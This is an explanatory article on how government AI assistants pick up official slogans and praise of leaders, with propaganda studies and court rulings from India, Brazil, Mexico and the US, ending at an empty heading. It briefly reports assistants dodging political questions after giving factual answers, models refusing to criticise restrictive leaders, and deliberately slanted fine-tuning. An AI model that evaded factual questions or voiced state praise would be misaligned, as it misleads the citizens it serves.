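# How government AI assistants should handle official slogans and messages that promote leaders

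## What official slogans and leader-centred messages are, and how an assistant comes to repeat them

A government assistant is an AI system that a public body runs to answer the public or to help its own officials write. It uses a large language model, a program that learns from very large collections of text to predict which words come next and writes its answers by making these predictions. Much official text contains phrases that give readers little information, such as mottos, brand names for policies, party phrases and thanks to a president. These phrases appear in the text assistants learn from, in their instructions and in the documents they search, and governments have to decide when an assistant should repeat them.

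In a trial that the Government of Canada (2025) describes on its blog, an assistant explained how to set up direct deposit for Old Age Security, the country's public pension. It said to follow the instructions on the direct deposit page, then allow one or two payment cycles. The answer came with a link to the official page and a warning that AI can make mistakes, and it credited nobody. In a presidential republic led by a fictional President Vale, a similar assistant might begin its answer, "Thanks to President Vale, pensioners can now receive their money directly." The pensioner doesn't learn how to get paid from this, yet it may well be true, since Vale may have signed the law. Experts checked the Canadian assistant's answers to 800 trial questions and rated 95% of the English ones and 94% of the French ones accurate. A reviewer who looks only for factual errors would have no reason to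 remove the thanks to Vale.

### Four classes of phrase

A state motto is a phrase that a constitution, a law or long custom has made a symbol of the state, whichever party governs. France's 1958 constitution, for example, makes "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity" the motto of the Republic. A programme slogan is a phrase the government of the day uses to brand its policies. Boris Johnson's government in Britain used "levelling up" to mean helping poorer regions catch up. A party slogan belongs to a political party or an election campaign. *The Power of the Powerless* (Havel, 1979), an essay on life in communist Czechoslovakia by a dissident who later became the country's president, discusses the party slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in its best-known passage.

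The thanks to President Vale belong to the last class, leader-centred messages, which are official texts that credit, praise or feature a named leader beyond what the information requires. In 2020, for example, the US Treasury printed "President Donald J. Trump" on the paper cheques it sent out as pandemic relief. Naming a leader doesn't make a message leader-centred when the information requires the name, as it often does. If a citizen asks who signed a decree, the assistant should give the name.

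Phrases move between these classes. "Levelling up" appeared in the Conservative Party's manifesto for the 2019 election, became the label for a set of government policies, and in 2021 entered the name of a ministry, the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 renamed the ministry within days. An assistant that searches British documents from 2019 to 2024 will find the phrase used as a campaign promise, as a policy brand and as part of a ministry's name. A party slogan can even become a state motto. The *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 ends with "Workers of the world, unite!", and the Soviet Union later put the phrase on its state arms. Where one party never leaves office, nobody can observe whether a phrase would survive a change of government, so it is very hard to tell a party slogan from a state motto.

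So an assistant cannot classify a phrase by its wording alone. It also needs the country and the date, and a list of approved or forbidden phrases will be out of date after the next election.

### Naming, reporting and voicing

How the assistant uses a phrase matters as much as the phrase's class. Suppose a resident of an English town asks who paid for the repairs to the library. The assistant might reply, "The money came from the Levelling Up Fund, a government grant scheme for local projects." Here the assistant is naming the scheme. The slogan is part of the official title, and leaving it out would make the answer worse because the resident will need that title to find the accounts.

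If the resident then asks what "levelling up" means, the assistant might reply: "It was the Johnson government's phrase for its policy of reducing differences between regions. Critics disputed how much the policy achieved." An assistant reports a slogan when it quotes or explains it and says whose it is. America.gov, the public assistant that the US government launched on September 29, 2026, gave a similar reply about a political claim that was not strictly a slogan, Donald Trump's statement that the country had its "worst inflation" ever under Joe Biden. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the assistant put the words in quotation marks and answered that the official record of consumer prices did not support them.

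A third reply to the question about the library could be: "Your library is one more example of how we are levelling up the country." This reply has the same facts as the first, but here the assistant is voicing the slogan, which means using it as its own statement. It quotes nobody, and "we" could mean the town, the ministry or the party.

Most of the hard cases fall between naming a programme and praising a leader in the assistant's own voice, because governments can build praise into a title. If a legislature calls a scheme the President Vale Pension Guarantee, an assistant that gives the correct name also promotes the president. It can reduce this effect by using the full title once, where the citizen needs it for a form or a search, and writing "the pension" after that.

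### Assistants for the public and assistants for officials

Public-facing assistants, such as Britain's GOV.UK Chat, answer citizens directly. In two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). If such an assistant repeats a slogan in its own voice, the slogan reaches the reader in the state's name, with no official in between.

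Staff-facing assistants help officials research, summarise and draft. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated systems, describes several. The British government's Redbox had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down in favour of commercial products. Switzerland has GovGPT, and the city of Hamburg has LLMoin. Some of these tools can rewrite material in official formats, such as a note for the Cabinet. In the United States, USAi lets federal staff chat with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others through one interface.

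Officials have legitimate uses for slogans that rarely come up in citizens' questions. A minister's speechwriter needs the programme slogan, and a press officer may want five variants of it. But the same phrasing can slip into a draft letter about a disability claim, and an official who is short of time may sign it without noticing. Rules on impartiality determine how far public servants may go in promoting the government's policies, and these rules differ by country.

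### Four routes into an answer

The first route is training data. A company develops a language model by collecting text from the web, books and other sources, and adjusting the model until it predicts that text well. If thousands of official pages and news stories attach the same slogan to the same policy, the model becomes likely to produce the slogan whenever the policy comes up. The developer chooses the data, but a government can publish a great deal of text, and state media have measurable effects on models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a test of seven chatbots by a Washington research institute, traces the left-leaning answers of mainstream models partly to the large share of training text from Reddit and Wikipedia. Nobody had to order that lean, and slogans can enter a model in the same unplanned way.

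Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples of good answers. They can use this step to give it a deliberate slant. Arya, a model from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings test, and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. Fine-tuning for a political line can succeed on average but still leave individual answers unpredictable. Brookings put each question to Arya three times, and its answers were inconsistent for 42.5% of the 80 questions. Some were garbled, with "Strongly agree" turning into "agreeStrongly". A slant can also be less deliberate. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

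Who controls fine-tuning depends on how the agency gets its model. AlgorithmWatch notes that GovGPT runs on Llama. Meta releases Llama for download, and anyone with a copy can train it further. Redbox was a "wrapper", a layer of software around models that OpenAI and Anthropic operate. An agency with a wrapper mostly takes the model as it comes and works with the other two routes.

The system prompt is the easiest of these to use. It contains standing instructions that the software places before whatever the user types, and the model produces an answer that fits both. An official at the deploying agency, the public body that sets up the assistant, can add the line "mention the President's pension reform when relevant" in the morning, and it will apply to every conversation that afternoon. A contractor may write the prompt instead, on the agency's orders. Citizens normally don't see the prompt.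 *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump promoting the new site with the line "The federal government no longer stands in your way". If someone had pasted that line into the system prompt as an example of tone, the assistant could have greeted people with it when they wanted to renew a passport.

In retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for the passages that best match a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer largely from those passages. If the best match for "pension direct deposit" is a press release that opens with thanks to President Vale, the model may repeat the thanks in its own words, without quotation marks. The agency controls which collections the software searches, but the documents' contents are up to web editors and press offices across government,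 most of whom were writing for a different purpose.

The retrieved documents only partly determine an assistant's answers. In the Brookings test, Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, yet its answers placed it on the left of both political quizzes. The articles it cited often had little to do with the question, so the model had to draw its answer from elsewhere. A question about a pension is different because the fetched page contains the answer, so the model is likely to stay close to the text. Retrieval is probably the most common way slogans get into everyday replies, and unlike the other ways, it can happen without anyone intending it.

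It is hard to tell from outside which of these routes produced an answer. On its first day, America.gov told users that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The Straits Times could not establish whether the administration had changed the settings. New training data is a very unlikely cause of such a fast change, but an edited system prompt, a filter on certain topics or a change in the documents the assistant draws on would fit. The cause of a similar change in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is also unclear. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates. Brookings thinks fine-tuning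 is the most likely explanation for Grok's shift to the right, though a new system prompt would explain an overnight change at least as well.

The user's words also affect the answer. AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts like those officials might use and changed only the addressee, from a politician of one German party to a politician of another. In one example, this reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Other cases showed no such effect.

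### What slogans do

Whether this matters depends on how slogans affect the people who see or hear them. Propaganda researchers have given three main answers. Their evidence comes from posters, poems, lectures and videos, mostly in authoritarian states, and applies to assistants only by analogy.

The obvious explanation for these messages is that they persuade people to think better of the government. This seems to hold best for soft propaganda, which *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) describes as ideology worked into films, music, games and other things people enjoy. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022), Mattingly and Yao showed Chinese respondents rousing nationalist videos. The videos increased anti-foreign feeling, which was still higher in a second survey five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise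 for its conduct in the Second World War. But these effects concern hostility to foreigners, which is quite different from gratitude to a leader for a pension.

Governments keep printing crude slogans even though these seem to persuade hardly anyone. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that the slogans signal strength. A state that can fill public space with messages nobody believes shows that it has resources and control to spare, which makes people less willing to challenge it. Huang first tested this idea using the compulsory political education courses at a Chinese university. Xavier Márquez, who studies leader cults, describes the test in a blog post with the same title as Huang's article, *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). Only 8% of the students said they had studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the content were no happier with the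 government than the rest, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. Márquez found the mechanism unclear, since able students might simply judge the government's strength more accurately. A commenter signing as "HF" replied that the study compared students of similar academic standing, whose attention to the lectures had varied for largely accidental reasons. That helps, but the researcher didn't assign how much each student remembered, so other differences between students could still explain the result.

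Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. In April 2016, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-work site and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group read a poem idolising Xi Jinping, written by an editor at the state news agency Xinhua, and saw a photograph of a slogan in which the state broadcaster professed absolute loyalty to the Party. The second read a vehement editorial against a businessman who had criticised the government. The third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers had liked the state broadcaster's New Year gala, and the fourth read nothing. All participants then rated the country and the government and said whether they would join a "collective walk", a well-understood code word for a protest.

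| Difference from the group that read nothing | Poem and slogan | Editorial | Gala report | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the government (0 to 1) | −0.086 | −0.016 | −0.022 | −0.041 |
| Sum of five attitudes (0 to 5) | −0.313 | −0.203 | −0.053 | −0.188 |
| Willingness to protest (0 to 1) | −0.067 | −0.084 | −0.059 | −0.069 |

The praise of Xi lowered people's opinion of the government the most, but it still made them less willing to protest. The gala report, which was blander than the others, left attitudes roughly unchanged. The protest results are not strong individually. Those for the poem and the gala report pass only the loosest usual test of statistical significance, although the pooled result passes a stricter one. Respondents were probably not just hiding a wish to protest out of fear, because they had just rated the government worse, which frightened people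 would presumably also avoid.

These findings are limited because participants were younger and better educated than the population, and they reported what they intended to do, not what they did. *Twisted Tongue* (2025), a study of China's sudden change of COVID policy, argues that slogans can also backfire on local officials in a crisis, because citizens can cite the central government's own words to justify resistance. Lutscher and Donnay's *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?* notes that in a democracy, a show of strength might backfire on the leader who stages it because of norms about how leaders should behave.

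The third answer concerns the person who repeats the slogan. In Havel's essay, a greengrocer puts a poster reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window among the onions and carrots, which head office delivered along with it. He has no views on the unity of workers, and a customer would remember whether he had tomatoes but not what was on the poster. He displays it because refusing would bring trouble, and the display signals to his superiors and possible informers that he is obedient and should be left in peace. Havel adds that the greengrocer would be ashamed to put up a sign that read "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient". The slogan's noble wording lets him hide his reason from himself. Everyone learns what is expected of them from the posters as a whole, which Havel calls a panorama, though nobody reads them in detail.

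Lisa Wedeen found something similar in Syria, where official rhetoric compared President Hafiz al-Asad's brilliance to the sun's. Her *Ambiguities after Asad* (2000) argues that the cult was meant to make citizens act "as if" they revered him, not to make them believe. The more absurd the performance, the more plainly it showed that the regime could make people obey. Her earlier article *Acting "As If"* (1998), which draws on two and a half years of fieldwork and interviews with over 100 people, opens with an example she heard from a friend of the soldier involved. A visiting officer ordered soldiers to recount their dreams. One after another described the leader's face lighting up the sky, until a soldier called M said he had dreamt that his mother was a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. The army beat and discharged him.

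Márquez (2018), in *Two Models of Political Leader Cults*, writes that a cult can be studied as propaganda that presents the leader well or as a ritual in which people take part for many reasons, and that the two reinforce each other. He thinks scholars have paid too little attention to the ritual, and uses the cult of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela to make his case. In a passage quoted by Inside Story, he says such displays arise when everyone knows that publicly recognising the leader's gifts brings rewards, or that silence brings punishment.

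### A speaker with no loyalty to display

A slogan in an assistant's answer can be evidence of obedience only in the people behind it, because the assistant has no shop to lose and no superior to reassure. Asking whether the assistant "means" the words therefore doesn't help. Someone who writes "credit the President where relevant" into a system prompt may be showing obedience as the greengrocer did, except that this one act affects every conversation. Or nobody may have given such an instruction, and the assistant may have taken the slogan from a press release that ranked first in its search. An agency that finds a slogan in its assistant's answers has to trace where it came from before it can say whether anybody was showing loyalty.

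A message can work as a signal even when the speaker isn't sincere. Márquez's post begins with the historian Paul Veyne's remarks on Trajan's Column in Rome. Nobody on the ground can make out its carvings above the first two turns. Veyne compares the column to loudspeakers in the streets of an authoritarian country, which matter more because they are everywhere than because of what they broadcast. An assistant that thanks the president in replies about pensions, parking permits and birth certificates would be much like those loudspeakers. Saying that nobody reads the line anyway is a fair reply to the worry that it persuades people, but it doesn't address the signal sent by repeating the line everywhere.

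A slogan may be more persuasive in an assistant's reply than on a poster. The answer about direct deposit is useful, polite and correct, so the reader has good reason to trust the sentence next to it. A slogan placed there is closer to soft propaganda than to a poem about a general secretary. Brookings also points to research in which personalised conversations with AI systems shifted people's opinions. But none of the experiments above put a slogan inside a helpful reply, so the size of the effect is a guess.

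With staff-facing assistants, the obedience account applies to the official who uses the draft. Praise that software adds automatically is weak evidence of the sender's loyalty, so ambitious officials may feel they have to add more. If the draft letter already opens with thanks to the minister, a cautious official who wants a plain letter must delete them, possibly in a file where a superior can see the change. Unlike the greengrocer, who had to put his poster up, this official displays the message by default.

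## Laws in India, Brazil and Mexico against promoting leaders with public money

The constitutions of Brazil and Mexico ban governments from promoting leaders with public money, and India's Supreme Court limited the practice in 2015. The United States mostly restricts what agencies may spend on promoting themselves. These rules predate government AI assistants, and no court seems to have applied them in 2025 or 2026 to text or pictures that an AI system produced. They therefore apply to assistants only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because judges have had to distinguish information about a public benefit from promotion of a politician.

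### Photographs in Indian government advertisements

In 2003 the campaign group Common Cause asked India's Supreme Court to stop governments from spending public money on advertisements that mainly promoted individual politicians or a party. The group agreed that advertisements about welfare schemes were useful, but objected that many credited a leader with the scheme, especially just before elections. The central government replied that advertising was a policy matter that judges should leave alone. In 2014 the court appointed a committee of three to draft guidelines, and on 13 May 2015 the court ruled on the draft in *Common Cause versus Union of India*.

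The draft covered text as well as pictures. Under it, governments were to avoid "glorification of political personalities", and their advertisements could not name the ruling party, show its symbol, attack the opposition or link to politicians' websites. The judges adopted these rules but changed the rule on photographs. The committee would have allowed pictures of the President, the Prime Minister and, in the states, the governor or chief minister. The judges removed the state leaders, added the Chief Justice of India, and let the remaining officeholders decide whether to appear.

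The judges reasoned that some government advertisement appears almost every day, and that a photograph makes the person in it look responsible for the benefit. Photographs could therefore build a "personality cult", which the judges called "a direct antithesis of democratic functioning". They added that an advertisement can always achieve its legitimate purpose without a picture of an officeholder. That argument applies to a prime minister at least as much as to a chief minister, and Frontline's *Distorted message* (2015) criticised the judgment for never justifying its exceptions.

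Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh still published pictures of their chief ministers after the judgment, according to Common Cause's *Cont.Pet.(C) 692/2015 in W.P. 13/2003*, a summary of a later petition. Six states asked for a review, arguing that the limits infringed fundamental rights and the federal structure. The central government also wanted a review, according to *Facing heat, now SC allows publication of photos of Chief Ministers, Governors* (2016), published on the day of the decision. Two of the states, West Bengal and Tamil Nadu, were about to hold elections.

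On 18 March 2016, in *State of Karnataka versus Common Cause and Ors* (2016), the same two judges of the Supreme Court of India extended the exception to governors and chief ministers. They also allowed the minister in charge of a department to appear in place of the Prime Minister or chief minister. The three-page order gives no reasons. The resulting list of people who may be pictured is longer than the one the judges had rejected as too generous ten months earlier.

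The other 2015 rules stayed in force, including the ban on glorification. The rule on pictures is easy to check, but it now exempts most of the people a government would want to show. The judges never explained how to recognise a glorifying sentence, although the rule on text has no exemptions. They also permitted advertisements that list a government's achievements after a period in office, because these keep citizens informed.

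### A mayor's surname in Brazil

Under Article 37, paragraph 1, of Brazil's constitution, official publicity about programmes, works and services must educate, inform or guide the public. It may not contain names, symbols or images that amount to personal promotion of authorities or public servants. *Publicidade institucional* (2021), an article in a Rio de Janeiro prosecutors' journal, links the permitted purposes to citizens' right to information.

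The paragraph doesn't ban names altogether. *Dos limites da propaganda institucional e do abuso* quotes a São Paulo court ruling that dismissed a suit over a municipal official's publicity. The court held that names, symbols and images may identify the author or sender of a message but may not promote that person.

A case from Teresina, a state capital in north-east Brazil, shows how little may count as personal promotion. Under Mayor Heráclito Fortes, the city's publicity used a symbol shaped like the letter H and the slogan "Unidos seremos mais fortes" ("United we will be stronger"). A lower court found that he had used official publicity for personal promotion, according to the ruling quoted by the news site Congresso em Foco. The appeal judges said they could not reassess the evidence, so the finding stood.

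The slogan would look harmless to a reader from another city, because "fortes" is the plural of the Portuguese word for "strong". It promoted the mayor only because "Fortes" was also the mayor's name. An assistant could pick up such a slogan from the city's web pages and repeat it without a reviewer noticing that it contained a politician's name. Filtering out the word would also remove the assistant's warnings about heavy rain, "chuvas fortes".

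### A loan letter in the Mexican president's voice

Mexico's ban is in the eighth paragraph of article 134 of its constitution. Official publicity must inform, educate or guide. It may never include "names, images, voices or symbols" that imply personalised promotion of a public servant, as quoted in the chapter *El artículo 134 constitucional. Apuntes desde la perspectiva electoral*.

In April 2020 the Mexican Social Security Institute posted letters on its website for small-business owners who qualified for pandemic loans. Applicants could download one of three versions. Two were written in the first person, one ending with President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's name and office and the other giving only his office. The last was in the third person and came from the "Federal Government". Three opposition parties complained. On 30 April a draft decision at the national electoral institute,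 INE (2020), proposed an interim measure against the letter because it was written in the first person singular, from the president's point of view.

A specialised chamber of the federal electoral court decided the case on 10 July. TEPJF's *Versión estenográfica de la Sesión Pública de Resolución por videoconferencia* (2020), the transcript of the hearing, sets out the chamber's reasoning. The institute argued that the letters were loan contracts. The judges replied that the rules the institute relied on belonged to a different programme, and that the letters were government publicity. They then applied a test with a personal, an objective and a temporal element.

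The personal element requires that people can identify the public servant. The president's name met this requirement in one letter, and the mention of his office alone was enough in the other.

The objective element concerns what the message does for that person, and the judges considered several features together. The programme's rules gave the president no role, and it was the institute's job to tell applicants whether they qualified. Yet successful applicants got letters in the president's voice, and some phrases suggested that they needn't provide security because of his personal beliefs. Rejected applicants got a letter signed by the institute. The judges saw no reasonable ground for having the president deliver good news and the institute bad news.

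The temporal element concerns the timing of the promotion relative to elections. The authorities had suspended local elections in Coahuila and Hidalgo, but the judges held that the letters still put the fairness of those elections at risk because political debate there had continued. It made no difference that López Obrador wasn't a candidate.

The chamber found personalised promotion in both first-person letters, which people had downloaded more than 105,000 times. It cleared videos of a press conference where the head of the institute showed one of the letters on a screen. The judge who drafted the ruling said that a name or office alone isn't enough for a violation, and the context has to show promotion. In the videos, the letter was one of several slides, and nobody read it out. The presiding judge disagreed because viewers could read an unlawful letter on the screen. He or she wanted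 to hold the head of the institute responsible as well.

### The prime minister on a vaccination certificate

Indian judges took a very different view of COVID-19 vaccination certificates, which people also downloaded from a government website. In August 2021 Peter Myaliparampil, a right-to-information activist in Kerala, paid 750 rupees for a vaccination at a private hospital. His certificate, from the national portal Co-WIN, had a colour photograph of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Modi's name and the words "Together, India will defeat COVID-19". Myaliparampil asked for a certificate without the picture. He argued that he was a captive audience because he had to carry the document to enter public places, and that the picture broke the limits in *Common Cause*.

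He also gave the court examples of messages that promoted Modi much more openly. The health ministry's website said "Thank You P.M. Modi", and the universities regulator had asked campuses to put up banners thanking Modi for free vaccines. But he requested an order only about the certificate, so the court never ruled on these messages.

The government's lawyer called the case frivolous and saw nothing wrong with a prime minister addressing the nation through a certificate. On 21 December 2021 a single judge of the High Court of Kerala (2021) agreed. He held that the Supreme Court's exception covered prime ministers and that the message raised morale in a pandemic. In response to the argument about a captive audience, he said that anyone who disliked the picture could look at the bottom of the certificate instead. He ordered Myaliparampil to pay 100,000 rupees in costs.

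Two judges of the High Court of Kerala (2022) dismissed the appeal a month later and cut the costs to 25,000 rupees. They accepted that the picture was meant to motivate people to get vaccinated, although people receive the certificate only after a dose. Their other reason matters more for assistants. The 2015 guidelines define government advertising as a message "conveyed and paid for by the government for placement in media". The judges found that the certificate fell outside this definition because people download it for their own use and the only public expense was maintaining the portal.

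The same reasoning would exempt nearly everything an assistant writes from the guidelines, because a citizen asks for the answer and reads it alone, and the agency doesn't buy any advertising space. But that reasoning applies to one certificate at a time, and the government had put the same picture on certificates across the country. The guidelines also expressly include written text and digital media. The Mexican chamber treated the institute's website, and the working hours of the staff who produced the letters, as public resources that an official had misused. The two courts were applying different laws, but the Mexican view of the costs is more convincing. An assistant's servers and the people who write its instructions also cost money, and praise in its answers uses both.

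### The "Viksit Bharat" messages

In March 2024 an account called Viksit Bharat Sampark sent WhatsApp messages to millions of Indians. "Viksit Bharat", or "developed India", is a programme slogan of the Modi government. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the messages came with a letter from Modi. The letter mostly presented his government's achievements over ten years, then asked for feedback. The account was registered at the address of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

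People kept receiving the "Viksit Bharat" messages after the Model Code of Conduct took effect for the upcoming general election. The code is the Election Commission's set of rules for parties and governments during a campaign. Two opposition parties accused the government of a "blatant violation", according to The Week's *Stop sending 'Viksit Bharat' messages to citizens* (2024).

The ministry said it had sent the messages on 15 March, before the code applied, and that "system architecture and network limitations" might have delayed some of them. The Election Commission of India didn't dispute this account in its letter of 21 March, *Regarding no further delivery of Messages regarding Viksit Bharat* (2024). It ordered the ministry to make sure that no more messages arrived while the code was in force, and to report back. The Wire noted that the commission announced no action over the messages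 already delivered.

The commission based its decision on the date, so it didn't need to decide whether the letter glorified Modi. It had taken a similar approach in 2021. According to a news report in the Kerala case file, it told officials to remove Modi's photograph from vaccination certificates in states that were about to vote. The Supreme Court had refused in 2015 to add a special restriction on advertisements before elections, so limits before elections come from the commission.

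An assistant makes the problem of late delivery worse. Suppose an official in President Vale's government adds "mention the President's pension reform when relevant" to the system prompt in January. Unless somebody removes the line, the assistant will keep producing new messages about the reform throughout a campaign in May. Press releases from before the campaign will also stay in the collection it searches. If the date of delivery matters, as it did for the commission, the agency can't defend itself by saying it wrote the instruction or the press release months earlier.

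### Faces, voices and sentences

The bans are easiest to apply to an assistant's appearance. An avatar with the president's face and a copy of the president's voice uses an image and a voice, both of which Mexico's article 134 names. Brazil's article 37 covers images and symbols, and after the Teresina case an agency there should be wary of a logo built from a mayor's initial. India's rule is less helpful. It permits so many leaders' photographs that a prime minister's portrait beside the chat window might well be lawful, and it is unclear whether a drawn or computer-generated face counts as a photograph. An agency can avoid these questions by choosing a plain design, which a reviewer can check in seconds.

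The Mexican objection to the first person also applies to assistants, but only when the "I" refers to a politician. An assistant can write "I can help you find the form" without promoting anyone. But if it played President Vale and wrote "I have approved your loan", it would repeat what the chamber found unlawful in the letters, even if it never named Vale.

Credit in an ordinary sentence is harder to judge. If a citizen asks who signed the pension decree, "President Vale signed it" identifies the author, which the São Paulo court allowed. "Thanks to President Vale, pensioners can now receive their money directly" would probably fail the Mexican test, because paying pensions is the agency's work. Vale's lawyers could reply that the president had a role because he or she signed the law, whereas López Obrador had no role in the loan programme's rules. In "President Vale's reform lets pensioners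 receive their money directly," the name may help the reader tell this reform from an earlier one, or it may be there only to give credit.

One way to test such sentences is to remove the leader and see what the citizen loses. This can work, as in the third-person Mexican letter, which told successful applicants the result without using the president. The Indian judges relied on the same idea when they wrote that an advertisement never needs an officeholder's photograph. That is nearly always true, but an officeholder's name is often needed, so an assistant can't just delete every leader.

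An agency could check whether its assistant links the president only to good news by comparing how often its answers about approved and refused applications mention the president. If Vale appears in the approvals and only the pension office appears in the refusals, the assistant is doing what the Mexican judges objected to, even though each answer might look innocent by itself.

The reasoning about responsibility is the hardest to apply to AI assistants. The Mexican chamber held only the official in charge of the institute's publicity responsible, because he had designed the letters and authorised their use. It cleared the president and the head of the institute because they had taken no part in this and had no duty to check his work. An official who writes praise into a system prompt is in much the same position as the one who designed the letters. But when an assistant takes a sentence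 of thanks from an old press release, nobody has designed or approved that answer, so on the majority's reasoning there may be nobody to hold responsible. The presiding judge, who was in the minority, thought senior officials have a duty of care over what their institution shows the public, which would cover this case better. But the judge who drafted the ruling said that the court's Superior Chamber had already told judges to check whether the applicable rules gave an official a duty to supervise the work. TEPJF's *SUP-PSC-31/2025* records that the specialised chamber no longer exists and that the Superior Chamber took over its pending cases. A Mexican dispute over an assistant's answers could therefore depend largely on whether the agency's own rules make anyone responsible for checking the answers.

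## The US Education Department's partisan automatic emails of 2025

In October 2025 the US Department of Education put partisan text into its employees' automatic email replies, and their union sued. An ordinary email system, not an AI assistant, sent the replies, and they blamed the opposition instead of praising a leader. The case is still relevant to assistants because the judge had to decide whose words an automatic message contains.

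### How the replies changed

The US government shut down on 1 October because Congress hadn't passed a law to fund it. In a shutdown, agencies furlough many of their staff, sending them home until funding resumes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described what happened next in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025), and neither side disputed the facts.

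On 30 September the department told staff who faced furlough to set an automatic email reply and gave them a template. The template's only message was that the department could not respond "due to a lapse in appropriations" and would reply once its funding resumed. Many employees used the template and then lost access to their email.

The next day, the department's deputy chief of staff for operations replaced employees' automatic replies across the whole system without telling them. The new text began "Thank you for contacting me" and said that the House of Representatives had passed "a clean continuing resolution", meaning a bill to extend existing funding without other changes. The next sentence, which caused the lawsuit, was "Unfortunately, Democrat Senators are blocking passage of H.R. 5371 in the Senate". One employee who still had access restored the neutral wording, then sent a test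 message from a private account and still got the partisan reply. A supervisor told another employee to leave the new text "as-is".

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union that represents over 2,000 of the department's employees, sued on 3 October and sent the Justice Department a cease-and-desist letter. Three days later the Education Department rewrote the message in the third person. The new version began "The Department employee you have contacted is currently in furlough status", but it kept the sentence about Democrats.

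*Judge says Education Dept. partisan out-of-office emails violated First Amendment* (Turner, 2025) reports that a department spokeswoman had already defended the message to NPR, the public radio network. She said it reminded people that Senate Democrats were refusing to fund the government, and asked, "Where's the lie?" She had a point about the individual facts, since the House had passed the bill and the Republican majority in the Senate needed some Democratic votes that it didn't get. But she didn't mention that Democrats withheld those votes mainly because they wanted to extend health insurance subsidies. As with the thanks to President Vale, a reviewer who checked only for factual errors might have let the text through.

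The emails also used "Democrat" as an adjective, a partisan usage common among Republicans. The party's own adjective is "Democratic". House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) objected to the same usage in a later airport video. An assistant that searches pages with this wording could easily copy it, and an official reading the draft could easily miss it.

Judge Christopher Cooper ruled for the union on 7 November. He ordered the department to remove the partisan text and permanently barred it from adding such text to the replies of employees on furlough or administrative leave. The order covered only the union's members, unless the department found it technically impossible to treat their accounts separately. The shutdown ended five days later, so the order had little time to affect the replies people received.

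The government had 60 days to appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education*, a copy of the court's docket last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no appeal. Its last entry is a notice the department filed on 12 November. The ruling therefore almost certainly stands, although a decision by one district judge doesn't bind other courts.

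### Why the department could not call the words its own

Under the doctrine of compelled speech, the First Amendment to the US constitution protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make pupils recite the Pledge of Allegiance. In 1977 it held that New Hampshire could not force a driver to display "Live Free or Die" on his number plate. State mottos like this one are the least partisan of the four classes of phrase, but a citizen could still refuse to display it.

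Public employees have weaker speech rights than other citizens because their employer needs some control over what they say at work. Under the *Pickering* test, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case, courts first ask whether the employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern. If so, they weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services. The First Amendment does not protect what employees say or write as part of their official duties. In 2006, for example, the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor had no First Amendment claim over a memo he had written to his supervisors as part of his job.

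The government argued that the automatic replies were its own speech, not the employees'. It also argued that even if readers attributed the words to the employees, setting an out-of-office message was one of the employees' duties, so the department could decide its content.

Cooper rejected the first argument because a recipient might reasonably think that the employee named in the reply's address had written it or at least accepted it, since people usually write their own out-of-office messages. The employees couldn't correct that impression because the department had locked them out of their accounts. Cooper thought that changing the message to the third person did not remove this risk. The Mexican judges had cleared a third-person loan letter, but that letter left the president out, while the department's revised message kept both the accusation and the employee's name.

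The second argument depended on how broadly one describes the job. An employee's duties certainly included setting an automatic reply, but not telling the public which party had caused the shutdown. Cooper thought the narrower description was right. Otherwise an agency could put any statement into an employee's reply and call it official work.

In balancing the interests, Cooper gave great weight to the employees' interest in staying neutral and described the government's side of the scale as "entirely empty". This was partly because the government's lawyers had argued that the *Pickering* test was the wrong one for compelled speech, and never said what the department gained from the message. A better-argued defence might have made the case closer, though it is hard to think of a good reason for sending messages that blame a political party under a civil servant's name.

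*First Amendment Lessons from the Shutdown About Government-Compelled Political Expression* (2026), published by AEI, a conservative research institute, argues that the ruling follows comfortably from established principles, even though Cooper called the circumstances unprecedented. Federal employees normally have to take such complaints to special labour agencies first, but Cooper heard this one because the shutdown had closed those agencies. When they are open, an employee with the same complaint might have to wait much longer to reach a judge.

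### The banners on agency websites

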